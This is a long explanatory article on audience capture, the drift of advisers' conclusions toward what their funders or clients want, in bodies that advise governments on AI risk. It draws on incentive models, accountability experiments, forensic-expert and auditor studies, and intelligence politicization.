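# Audience Capture in Institutions That Advise Governments on AI Risk

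## What audience capture means and who advises governments on AI risk

Audience capture occurs when an adviser's conclusions drift beyond what the evidence supports, toward what the people it depends on want to hear. This can happen without anyone giving an order, and without the adviser lying or even noticing. It matters for artificial intelligence because ministers and officials can seldom judge the dangers themselves. They have to ask others whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, how soon machines might do most office work, or whether a company's safeguards work. The people they ask all depend on someone for money, appointments or goodwill.

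### From online performers to institutions

The current sense of "audience capture" comes from the internet rather than the study of government. In media studies, it was once a neutral term for the methods broadcasters use to measure and keep their viewers. The newer sense reached a wide public in May 2018, when the journalist Bari Weiss wrote in The New York Times about a loose group of podcasters and commentators who lived largely on their fans' support. Weiss credited the phrase to Eric Weinstein, a mathematician in the group, in a passage that the Hannah Arendt Center reprinted in *The Intellectual Dark Web* (2018). Stories about left-wing outrage were popular with the fans, so the commentators found it hard not to supply more.

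*The Perils of Audience Capture*, a 2022 essay by Gurwinder Bhogal, who publishes under the first name alone, gave the idea its best-known illustration. It tells the story of Nicholas Perry, a vegan violinist who began posting videos in 2016 to little notice. A year later Perry gave up veganism and started filming himself eating. Viewers dared him to eat more, and he ended up eating whole fast-food menus in one sitting for more than six million subscribers. Gurwinder argues that the cause was psychological as well as commercial. People build their sense of self from what they imagine others see in them (the sociologist Charles Cooley called this the "looking glass self"), so a performer who studies the comments every day slowly turns into the caricature that viewers reward. Relying on the audience for income can strengthen the effect. In one of Gurwinder's political cases, a broadcaster who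 had lost a radio post told followers that their subscriptions were now the family's only income, and then, on Gurwinder's reading, gave them more and more of what they had come for.

These are anecdotes, and there is little scholarly work on the idea. Jurg, Tuters and Picone (2024), in *Alex, DO NOT BACKPEDAL ON SANDY HOOK!*, analysed some 1.8 million comments from the YouTube channel of Alex Jones, an American broadcaster who had for years called the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax. In June 2017 Jones partly withdrew the claim in a television interview. The researchers closely read 1,423 comments about Sandy Hook and found fans calling Jones a sell-out and commanding him not to back down. They propose "audience capture" as a name for the processes by which audiences influence influencers. The study documents pressure from fans but does not establish capture, because it did not measure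 how well the pressure worked and Jones had just moved away from what these fans wanted.

The term "audience capture" is an imperfect fit for a government laboratory or a panel of professors. A YouTuber responds to a crowd of strangers whose loudest members set the tone, while an official tester answers to a few known people who rarely praise or criticize openly but who approve the budget. There is no reason to assume that an audience affects an institute with a staff, a review procedure and a legal mandate in the same way it may affect a performer's personality. But like a YouTuber, an adviser needs its audience's approval and can change to suit that audience without anyone deciding that it should. Whether this happens in advisory institutions is a separate empirical question, and the YouTube cases are not evidence on it.

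### Three conditions

For an institution, the term applies only when three conditions hold together:

1. The adviser depends on someone, whether for money, appointment, access or renewal.
2. That party has a known preference about the answer.
3. The adviser's conclusions move toward the preference by more than the evidence warrants.

The party in question is often the client, the official or body that receives the advice and acts on it. It may also be the funder, who pays for the advice and may or may not be the client, or someone else, such as a minister who picks a panel's members.

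To make the third condition more exact, suppose an adviser estimates the chance that a certain class of AI model will enable a serious cyberattack within five years. Let *e* be the estimate that the evidence supports, *c* the estimate that the adviser delivers, and *p* the figure that the client would like to see. The adviser has drifted when *c* differs from *e* in the direction of *p*. Suppose *e* is 10%. A client who wants to approve the models with little scrutiny prefers a low figure, and the adviser delivers 5%. Another client, whose new department needs a threat to justify its budget, prefers a high figure, and its adviser delivers 20%. Both advisers have drifted. In practice, nobody observes *e* directly, so a single honest mistake in the direction of *p* looks just like drift.

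Audience capture requires that an adviser's judgement actually moved. Dependence and a known preference are much easier to document, but they don't establish that it did. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes a similar gap in the evidence about railroad regulation. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission would incline more to the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one interested observer expected them to. Similarly, an adviser has a conflict of interest if a personal, financial or institutional stake could influence its judgement,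 whether or not it does, so a conflict of interest alone is not evidence enough of audience capture.

### What it is not

Fraud is the easiest related problem to distinguish from audience capture. A tester who invents results knows it and leaves a false record that an investigator can find. Every number a captured tester records may be true, because the bias is in which tests the staff chose to run, which caveats they moved to an appendix, and how soon they stopped checking once the result looked welcome.

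Advisers also change their minds for good reasons, and officials often know things that advisers do not. If a ministry shows its adviser secret test results and the adviser comes to agree with the ministry, that is persuasion rather than capture. In principle, one way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the same evidence would have changed the adviser's view as much if it had come from someone with no power over the adviser's budget.

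Answering a client's legitimate question is not capture either. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires US intelligence analysts to address issues relevant to their customers, but forbids them to shape their assessments for a particular audience, agenda or policy viewpoint. These rules are compatible because the client may choose the question and the deadline, while the evidence should determine the answer. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists who cut themselves off from governments altogether can make their findings irrelevant to policy. Still, a client who asks only about a technology's benefits will get a one-sided report from even the most honest adviser. That is the client's fault, unless the adviser presents the answer as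 the whole picture.

Scholars of intelligence use the term "politicization" for the bending of intelligence estimates to fit a government's policy preferences, whether by order or through quieter pressure. Much of what this older term describes is audience capture, but it also covers direct orders, which leave no room for unconscious drift.

People use the term "regulatory capture" loosely in arguments about AI. It means policy that serves an industry against the public interest because of that industry's influence on policymakers. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971, arguing that industries as a rule acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, under which the diversion from the public interest must be consistent or repeated and must come about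 "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), also say that influence alone is not capture. A company that successfully lobbies for a rule that benefits the public has not captured its regulator.

Audience capture concerns advice, whereas regulatory capture concerns policy. An adviser can be captured by anyone they depend on, including the government itself or a charity that wants stricter rules, and nobody has to intend it. Accusing an institution of regulatory capture presupposes some account of the public interest, which Daniel Carpenter concedes in ProMarket is hard to define. He suggests that one workable approach is to look to the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Accusing an institution of audience capture instead presupposes an account of what the evidence supports, which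 is hard to establish but does not require agreement about what society should want.

Governments and their advisers can be captured separately. A minister can overrule sound advice to please an industry, and a captured panel can write a report that changes no policy. The two kinds of capture overlap when companies influence government through intermediaries. Wei and colleagues call this indirect capture, and the intermediaries they list include academics, think tanks and the private bodies that audit AI systems or set standards for them.

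### Who the advisers are

LSE's *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research* (2017) argues that patrons can put pressure on consulting firms, government policy teams, international institutions, universities and think tanks alike. Five kinds of adviser matter most on AI risk. Official testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine models for governments. Expert panels review the state of knowledge. Think tanks study and propose policy. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test AI companies' models. Forecasting units collect and combine probability estimates about future events.

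| Adviser | Who pays | Who appoints | Who receives the advice | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official testing bodies | The government, usually through a parent department | Ministers or senior officials | Ministers, security agencies, sometimes companies and the public | The government |
| Expert panels | The convening government or international body; members' employers often bear the cost of their time | The convening body, often from a list of nominees | One government or many | The convening body, by letting the mandate lapse |
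| Think tanks | Governments, foundations, companies, private donors | Their own boards and directors | Officials, legislators, the press | Each funder, when a grant or contract runs out |
| Third-party evaluators | Foundations, governments or the company under test | Their own boards; whoever commissions a test picks the evaluator | The company, then often governments and the public | The company, by closing access; the funder, by stopping payment |
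| Forecasting units | The agency, foundation or firm that wants the forecast | The host agency or the unit's own managers | Officials who plan and budget | Whoever commissions the forecasts |

The cells describe the usual pattern, but one party often fills several of them. The same government provides CAISSI's $10 million a year, hires and fires its director, and receives its findings. In April 2026 it fired one director within days of hiring him, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Think tanks can have many funders, but the largest may be the government whose officials read their reports. The Quincy Institute, itself a think tank with its own funders, reported in *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) that the American think tanks it examined received $1.5 billion from the US government, most of it from the Department of Defense, and $110 million from foreign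 governments.

### Why AI risk is exposed

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), regulatory capture is easier in sectors with rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and a high concentration of resources, and AI is a prime example of all three. The same conditions affect advisers. Advice about AI risk has a further weakness because its errors take a long time to show up in real-world outcomes.

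A weather forecaster learns tomorrow whether today's forecast was any good. Someone who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 will wait decades, and may learn very little even then. If a rival had said 1% and no catastrophe happens, the evidence favours the rival by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, because the rival gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the first forecaster gave it 0.90. If governments heed a warning and take precautions, and no catastrophe follows, it is also hard to tell whether the warning was correct or a false alarm. Advisers learn within weeks, however, whether the client is pleased. Some claims about AI can be tested much sooner. An evaluator who reports that a model can break into a particular kind of network can expect others to check within days, which leaves less room for drift toward what the client wants to hear.

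The companies also own much of the evidence. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which US government researchers crash the cars themselves and publish the data. For AI models, the Biden administration relied on leading companies' voluntary agreement to share details with its testing centre. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had withheld important information, and one pointed to GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than it had about earlier models. Anyone can run tests on a model if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, but advisers need permission to examine other models closely.

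Few AI experts have no ties to companies or major funders. Industry pays for much of AI research, and four of the forty members of the UN's scientific panel on AI hold their main posts at large US technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared the field to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible authorities stood outside the industry. Experts who avoid ties to companies may depend on a few foundations instead. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the field. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of extinction risk, got nearly half of its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 from one funder, Open Philanthropy. This shows that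 the centre depended on that funder, but not that it would otherwise have said anything different.

Finally, some audiences pay to promote alarm about AI, and others pay to promote reassurance. One trade association spent $25 million on advertisements about beneficial uses of AI, as an interviewee told Wei and colleagues. The AI safety group Public First Action has passed at least $5.5 million to political campaign committees without naming the donors, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Both sums are signs that funders will pay to promote a conclusion, though neither bought advice to a government. The two audiences also overlap more than the usual contrast between industry and safety campaigners suggests. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, notes that the co-founders of the AI company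 Anthropic have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and that much of it may flow to AI safety groups. The post likens the result to regulatory capture that nobody chose. This is conjecture about incentives, but it is enough to show that the label "industry money" doesn't reveal which way an adviser is likely to be biased.

Pressure on an adviser can come from five sources. The first is the adviser's own incentives, since people who hope for another contract, or for a reputation as sound, can guess what will be well received without being told. A government client can keep asking until it gets an answer it likes, or stop inviting people whose answers it dislikes. A funder decides which questions get studied. An appointer can choose people who already agree with it, and this selection effect can tilt a panel even when every member is sincere. Finally, a company that grants access to its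 models can withdraw it, which may end a third-party evaluator's work.

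## Why a well-meaning adviser drifts toward the client's view

An adviser's incentives can pull its conclusions toward the client's view even when the client wants the truth. These incentives arise because a minister who can't check an estimate of AI risk against the facts must judge it by something else, often the minister's own opinion. Economists have worked out what follows if everyone behaves rationally. Psychologists have run experiments on what happens to the adviser's judgement, which the economic models mostly leave out.

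### Rewarding agreement

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modelled a firm that pays workers according to their boss's subjective opinion of their work. The boss wants to know some number. A worker can find out more about it, but only through effort that the boss cannot see, and he has no reason to make that effort unless good work is rewarded. The boss can't pay for accuracy, because nobody will learn the true number and he has only a rough estimate of his own. Two people who study the same question carefully will tend to arrive at similar answers, so a report far from the boss's estimate is a sign of careless work, and paying more for reports close to his estimate does make the worker try harder. But as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains in its restatement of the model, the worker can also earn more by putting effort into finding out what the boss thinks, which tells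 the boss nothing about the number.

Suppose the number is a risk score and nobody has any prior information about it (a flat prior). The adviser's tests give 40, and a chance remark suggests that the boss's estimate is about 10. The tests and the boss's estimate may both be wrong, and the remark may misstate the boss's estimate. Suppose these three separate errors each have a variance of 100, which means a typical size of 10 points.

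To estimate the truth, the adviser should weight each piece of information by the inverse of its variance. The test result differs from the truth by one error, with a variance of 100. The hint differs from it by two errors, with a total variance of 200, so it gets half the weight, and the best estimate is (2 × 40 + 10) / 3 = 30. If the adviser is instead rewarded for agreeing with the boss, he tries to guess the boss's estimate. The hint differs from that estimate by one error and the test result by two, so the weights swap and he reports (40 + 2 × 10) / 3 = 20.

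The boss has studied the question too, so an honest adviser who learned of his view would move from 40 to 30. Only the further move to 20 is drift, because it goes beyond what the evidence warrants. The adviser in this model knows that 20 is not the best estimate, so the model explains why advice drifts but not why the adviser might fail to notice.

A boss who understands all this still can't simply correct for it, because the report is a single number that mixes two things he doesn't know, the test result and the hint. A report of 20 could come from a test result of 40 and a hint of 10, or from 60 and 0. The best he can do is substitute his own estimate for the hint and work backwards. This doubles the hint's error, so the test result he recovers has an error variance of 500 instead of 100. Combining it with his own estimate brings the error variance down to about 83. It would have been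 100 with no adviser and 50 if the adviser had handed over the raw 40, so two thirds of the value of the advice is lost.

A firm can stop rewarding agreement by giving up incentive pay, but it then gets less effort. Prendergast shows that this may still be the firm's best choice, because it gets more honest reports. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, prove that the firm doesn't have to choose, since a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both effort and a truthful report. This corrects the theory by showing that conformity comes from the terms of the reward and not from subjective judgement as such. The result is less useful to a government laboratory, whose main reward is next year's budget, because no contract specifies how that budget depends on what the laboratory reports.

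Under this model, the boss can take one easy precaution by keeping his opinion to himself until the report is in. If the adviser in the example knew for certain that the boss's estimate was 10, he would report 10, although the evidence would then support 25. Overcoming Bias observes that real bosses of yes-men do the reverse and make their views plain. One explanation it offers is that bosses have bosses too, who may think less of a manager whose staff disagree with him. Making advisers compete is not a sure remedy. Nyman and Cummins (2013), in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, find that competition for a prize can itself turn employees into yes-men, who agree too much with preconceived notions.

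### A reputation for competence

Many advisers earn fixed salaries and get nothing directly for agreeing with the client. They still need the client to think them competent, and this is enough to bias their advice. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed why in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), a model of newspapers whose readers cannot tell good reporting from bad. Readers reasonably treat a report that fits their beliefs as a sign of quality, so a newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy slants its reports toward those beliefs.

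The same reasoning applies to a client who is 90% sure that a class of AI models poses little risk. Half of all advisers are first-rate, and their tests always point to the right answer. The other half are ordinary, and their tests are right 70% of the time. The client can't tell which kind it has hired.

If everyone reports honestly, a first-rate adviser will warn in 10% of cases, which is how often the client expects the risk to be high. An ordinary adviser will warn correctly in 7% of cases (70% of 10%) and mistakenly in 27% (30% of 90%), or 34% in total. Warnings therefore come from ordinary advisers more than three times as often as from first-rate ones, so a client that hears one should lower its belief that the adviser is first-rate from 50% to 10/44, or about 23%. First-rate advisers give reassurance in 90% of cases and ordinary ones in 66%, so reassurance should raise that belief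 to 90/156, or about 58%. The client makes no error in reasoning this way. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2023) describes the same problem in government at large, where a rational but imperfectly informed principal will sometimes reward bad actions over good ones, and making officials more accountable then makes them serve the public worse.

An ordinary adviser whose tests come out badly can find a respectable reason to keep quiet. If it accepts the client's 90% confidence that risk is low as a fair starting point, and accounts for how often its own tests give wrong results, it should put the chance of high risk at about 21%. It can then sincerely believe that risk is probably low, but the client never hears that the chance of high risk is about twice the 10% it had assumed.

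Ordinary advisers won't suppress all their warnings, because then only first-rate advisers would warn, and a client who knew this would treat every warning as proof of quality. In this example, if first-rate advisers always report what they find and ordinary ones care only about their reputation, ordinary advisers hold back about 71% of their warnings in equilibrium. At that rate, a warning and a reassurance do equally little for an adviser's reputation.

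Gentzkow and Shapiro found that slant weakens when the audience later learns the truth from another source. The table shows the client's belief that the adviser is first-rate, again starting from 50% and assuming the client expects honest reports.

| Report | Truth never comes out | Truth comes out and the report was right | Truth comes out and the report was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 23% | 59% | 0% |
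| Reassurance | 58% | 59% | 0% |

An adviser who is certain that the risk is high can falsely reassure the client or give an honest warning. False reassurance earns 58% if the truth stays hidden and nothing if it emerges. An honest warning earns 23% if the truth stays hidden and 59% if it emerges. Honesty earns more on average once the chance of the truth emerging passes about 37%.

Feedback does less for an adviser who doesn't know whether its tests are first-rate or ordinary. After a bad result, that adviser should put the chance of high risk at 39%. If the truth is certain to come out, a warning will leave the client 23% confident, on average, that the tests are first-rate, and reassurance will leave the client 36% confident. The advantage of reassurance shrinks from 35 points to 13 but remains, because an adviser limited to a yes-or-no verdict does better by naming the likelier outcome.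 A client who asked for a probability instead could learn that the figure was 39% rather than 10%.

On this account, advice should lean furthest toward the client's view when the facts take longest to emerge, so long-range forecasts of catastrophe are more exposed to this bias than claims about what a model can do today. Prompt feedback doesn't guarantee unbiased advice, though. Official economic forecasts tend to be optimistic even though the real figures arrive within a year or two. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce slant, because a rival's report may expose a false one. This is compatible with Nyman and Cummins, since competition helps when it brings out the truth but can do harm when the rivals are all trying to impress the same judge.

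### Advisers who disagree with the client

If agreement is so easy to get, a client might do better to hire an adviser who starts out disagreeing. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) analyses that choice. In the model, the adviser and the client both want a decision that fits the facts, but they start with different expectations of what the facts are. The client can't observe how much effort the adviser puts into finding evidence. Any evidence the adviser presents can be verified, so the adviser can hide evidence but can't falsify it.

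Suppose a client expects a risk score of 20, an adviser expects 40, and each gives a new test result as much weight as their prior expectation. If the test comes out at 50, the adviser's estimate rises to 45. Disclosing the result moves the client to 35, 10 points away, which the adviser much prefers to leaving the client at 20. If the test comes out at 10, the adviser's estimate falls to 25. Disclosing the result would move the client down to 15, which is 10 points away, while withholding it keeps the client at 20, only five points away. An adviser with no wish to deceive anyone about the right policy therefore withholds the low result.

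When an adviser reports no evidence, a client who knows that advisers may withhold unwelcome findings will suspect that this one has done so, and will move a little further away from the adviser's view. Che and Kartik call this a "prejudicial effect". It gives an adviser who disagrees with the client a reason to search, since only hard evidence will dispel the suspicion. The hope of persuasion is a stronger reason, because an adviser who thinks the client is wrong expects evidence to change the client's mind, while a like-minded adviser expects it to change little. The dissenter therefore searches harder but discloses less than the like-minded adviser, who shares everything found.

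Che and Kartik prove that the client should choose an adviser with at least some difference of opinion. When the disagreement is slight, the benefit of the adviser's extra effort outweighs the negligible amount of information withheld. Letting the adviser make the decision weakens the incentive to work, because the adviser no longer has to persuade anyone. An adviser who both expects a certain answer and would gain from it searches harder than one whose interest and opinion conflict. Examples would include a company consultant who thinks AI models are safe and a campaigner who thinks they are dangerous and wants them banned. Such people may be worth hearing for the evidence they find, provided that someone else looks for what they left out.

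An adviser who wants to persuade may also limit the advice to what the client will accept. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who ranks a set of projects just as the client does but gives no weight to what the client would gain by rejecting them all. Fearing a refusal, the adviser recommends a project that looks good over one that is better, which sometimes leaves both adviser and client worse off. A think tank is in much the same position if it privately favours one safeguard but proposes a more presentable one because the minister might otherwise do nothing.

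### Answering to an audience

The people in these models consciously calculate what to do. Experiments can test whether real people shift their views for an audience and whether they notice.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on people who expect to justify their judgements to others. When people know what their audience thinks, they tend to move toward that view. Accountability sometimes reduced bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made bias worse. It led to more careful and self-critical thinking only when people learned of it before forming an opinion, did not know the audience's views, and believed the audience cared about accuracy, was reasonably well informed and had a legitimate reason to ask.

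*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports one of the main experiments behind this conclusion. The researchers asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to defend them, on tape, to another participant who was liberal, conservative or of unknown opinions. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on the issues before stating their positions, and the other half stated their positions first.

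Among those who wrote first, the anonymous group averaged 4.80 on a seven-point scale where higher scores were more liberal. Those expecting a liberal audience averaged 5.49, and those expecting a conservative one averaged 4.37. People who didn't know their audience's views averaged 4.68, close to the anonymous group, but their reasoning was more complex. They scored 2.05 on a seven-point scale of how far they recognised and connected different sides of an issue, compared with 1.56 for the anonymous group. The two groups who knew the audience's views scored 1.66 and 1.76.

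The shift appeared only in participants who had time to think before stating a position. Those who had to state one at once did not move significantly toward the audience, even though they also knew whom they would face. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be a quick reflex that let people avoid both argument and thought. They concluded instead that people had imagined how the other person saw the question and adopted some of that view. When the researchers controlled for the thoughts that participants had written down, the shift became smaller but did not vanish, so some of it may have been tact. If this holds for professional work, a long study gives an adviser more opportunity to drift than a snap judgement does.

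Among people who had already stated a position, those who expected to defend it gave simpler and more one-sided reasons than the anonymous group did, with complexity scores of 1.32 to 1.47 against 1.64. Staff at an institution that has published its estimate may likewise resist evidence against it, and just as firmly whether the client would have liked or hated that evidence.

These people had no professional stake in the answer. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) came closer to working life by simulating a meeting about advertising copy with account, research and creative staff from real agencies. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than attend to the most accurate information.

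### Experts who know who hired them

The closest experimental parallel to official advice on risk comes from the courts. Forensic psychologists estimate how dangerous an offender is, often for one side in a case, and lawyers have long suspected that the side affects the estimate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) lists three possible reasons. The expert may knowingly give the opinion they are paid to give, may unconsciously shade an opinion to help the team, or may be an outlier whom the lawyers picked for holding a convenient view. It is hard to tell from ordinary court records which reason applies, because lawyers choose their experts.

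Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether experts favour the side they work for even when lawyers haven't chosen them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard risk instruments. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores, with a gap between the groups of up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. The gap was wider on the instrument that left more to the expert's judgement.

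The experimenters decided which side each expert worked for, so a selection effect can't explain the result. But the experiment had no group working for a neutral party, so it doesn't show whether the prosecution's experts leaned up, the defence's leaned down, or both. It also doesn't distinguish the hired gun from the loyal team member. The experts' beliefs about themselves suggest loyalty. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist quoted in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, sums up the profession's attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me". Even after Murrie and colleagues sent the participants their scores for comparison, they still did not see themselves as biased.

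Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested more directly whether people believe their biased assessments by comparing their public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party influenced both, even when people had a clear incentive to be objective in private. Someone merely telling the client what it wanted to hear would have given a different private answer. The researchers infer that the participants believed their biased assessments.

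Auditors show how the same bias could build up over years of work for one client. A company's managers commonly choose the firm that checks its accounts, and can replace it after a critical report. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), a theory and review paper published after the collapse of the energy company Enron, centers on "moral seduction", a slow build-up of pressures that most professionals do not notice. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine the rest more critically. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is to approve other people's figures.

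Moore and colleagues offer a hypothesis about how a small concession by Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, might have grown. In the first year, the auditor allows an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. In the second, the client goes slightly past the edge, and the auditor can't object without admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation and hopes the client will correct it. By the fourth, they are covering it up together. This is not a record of what Andersen's staff thought, but it explains why inquiries that look for an incriminating memo so often find none, since nobody need have intended anything corrupt.

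The evidence on auditors is weaker than the evidence on court experts. Moore and colleagues grant that the evidence is only indirect on whether the client's power to hire and fire harms audit quality, and that studies of consulting fees have conflicting results. One critic, Nelson, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. That is a judgement about policy and does not answer Nelson's complaint about the data. Better data came later from a field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories.

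### From individuals to institutions

The models describe one adviser and one client, and most of the experiments tested people individually. At an institute, a report goes through many people, including colleagues, reviewers and a director.

Averaging the estimates of several analysts reduces their independent errors but not a bias they share. If ten analysts make independent errors, each with a variance of 100, the average of their estimates has a variance of 10. If all ten also lean ten points toward the minister's view, the average still leans ten points, and their agreement makes it look more trustworthy. Internal review has the same weakness when the reviewers depend on the same budget as the analysts. Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to account, but Moore and colleagues report that senior management overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

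Bias may also spread from one colleague to another. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models people in a joint enterprise who can face bad news or ignore it. Facing it is more painful when colleagues are ignoring it and their mistakes will hurt everyone, because the realist then knows where the project is heading. So when some people deny bad news, others are more tempted to deny it too. Leaders affect their subordinates' prospects more than the reverse, so subordinates in effect take their beliefs from their leaders. Bénabou's evidence includes the behavior of mid-level managers who packaged home loans into securities before the 2008 crash. They were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, so they seem to have shared their firms' optimism about housing. People who were already optimistic about housing may also have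 been more likely to take such jobs. Bénabou noted at the time that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm.

Some features of public institutions counter this drift. A civil servant with a secure post has less to gain from pleasing a minister than a consultant has from pleasing a client. Agencies also tend to answer to more than one audience. Tetlock, in an interview with Government Executive (2017), described the US government as a complex entity with many checks and balances. A testing body that must satisfy both a sceptical legislature and an enthusiastic ministry cannot please both by agreeing with one, so its position is closer to that of the participants who did not know their audience's views. This protection weakens as the audiences' views converge, and if both want the same answer, the body in effect faces a single known audience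 again.

Courts have a safeguard against biased experts that governments often lack when they take advice on AI risk. If the prosecution's expert is biased, the defence can call an expert who leans the other way, and the judge or jury hears both. A government that relies on one testing body to estimate a model's danger hears only that body's view, and may not know which way it leans.

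## How intelligence estimates are bent toward policy

Governments also rely mainly on one source, their own intelligence agencies, to learn what foreign powers are planning. Analysts at these agencies estimate dangers that an adversary is trying to hide, often for leaders who have already chosen a policy. The politicization of their estimates is the best-documented problem related to audience capture. In a few cases, archives that are now open show who pressured whom and how the numbers changed.

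### Distance and usefulness

Within a few years of the CIA's founding in 1947, American officials were arguing about how close analysts should be to policymakers. The case for distance is associated with Sherman Kent, who directed the US Office of National Estimates from 1953 to 1967. An analyst who helps make a policy acquires a stake in its success, and one who enjoys being included in policymakers' meetings has a reason not to tell them what they don't want to hear. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) cites a former chair of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, who warned that the excitement of a crisis makes objectivity impossible inside the "magic circle" around a leader.

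Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, is associated with the case for closeness to policymakers. He told the agency's staff in 1992 that if they ignored what interested policymakers, their work would have no bearing on foreign policy. Gregory Treverton, another scholar whom Rovner cites, adds that analysts seldom answer questions policymakers haven't asked, and that policymakers seldom listen when analysts do. Kent and Gates disagreed less than their followers suggest. Kent also wanted guidance from policymakers, and thought being too far from them was more dangerous than being too close.

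Relevance and independence are still in tension. To be useful, an analyst has to know what the minister is about to decide, and can then usually guess which answer the minister would prefer. According to Warner (2019), in *Politicization and Advantage*, the political scientist Richard Betts regards the problem as inherent in government's use of intelligence. Betts thinks analysts may present an assessment in a way that engages a policymaker's concerns, but must not let policy preferences determine the judgement itself.

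The presentation of an estimate is hard to separate from its judgements, because presentation changes what a reader takes away. *The Perils of Politicization*, a 2010 handbook chapter by Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA, compares a paper that calls a claim true with some exceptions to one that calls it false with some exceptions. Both papers may rest on the same judgements, but a busy minister will remember only "true" or "false" and forget the exceptions.

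### How an estimate bends

The crudest way to bend an estimate is for a superior to change the text. Curlee (2026) recalls in *What They Want to Hear* that one morning in March 2005, when she was a junior analyst in Baghdad, a general sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph of rising attacks, and changed "minimal progress" to "progress" an hour before a call with the president. Pillar thinks that such direct pressure is rare and often fails, because analysts know it is improper. A leader can get the same result more safely by appointing a compliant intelligence chief.

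A house view takes hold when an agency belongs to a department that wants a certain answer, managers promote the people whose work supports it, and the rest learn what to write. US Air Force intelligence, whose parent service wanted money for missiles and bombers, gave higher estimates of the Soviet nuclear threat than other agencies did. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether managers are enforcing a house view or high standards. When Gates was the CIA's deputy director in the 1980s, he edited drafts closely and sent many back. He said he was demanding rigour, but some analysts thought he wanted hawkish conclusions, and Rovner reports that they began trying to predict what would be acceptable.

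Leaders can also leave an estimate alone and quote it selectively. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Bush administration combined fragments of genuine reporting to suggest an alliance between Saddam Hussein's government and al-Qaeda. The agencies could vouch for individual facts but, as Pillar explains, were not authorised to publicly dispute the administration's interpretation of them. This is not audience capture, because the analysts need not have changed their judgement, but the public may think that the agencies agree with the administration.

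Repeated questioning can create a similar impression even when nobody misquotes anything. A policymaker asks for any sign of a link between two enemies, and the agency searches and finds little. The policymaker asks again, so analysts search further and write more papers. Each paper may be scrupulous, but together they cover only one side, because nobody has asked for evidence that the two enemies distrust each other. Pillar notes that the policymaker may then conclude from the number of papers that there must be a link, forgetting whose interest produced them.

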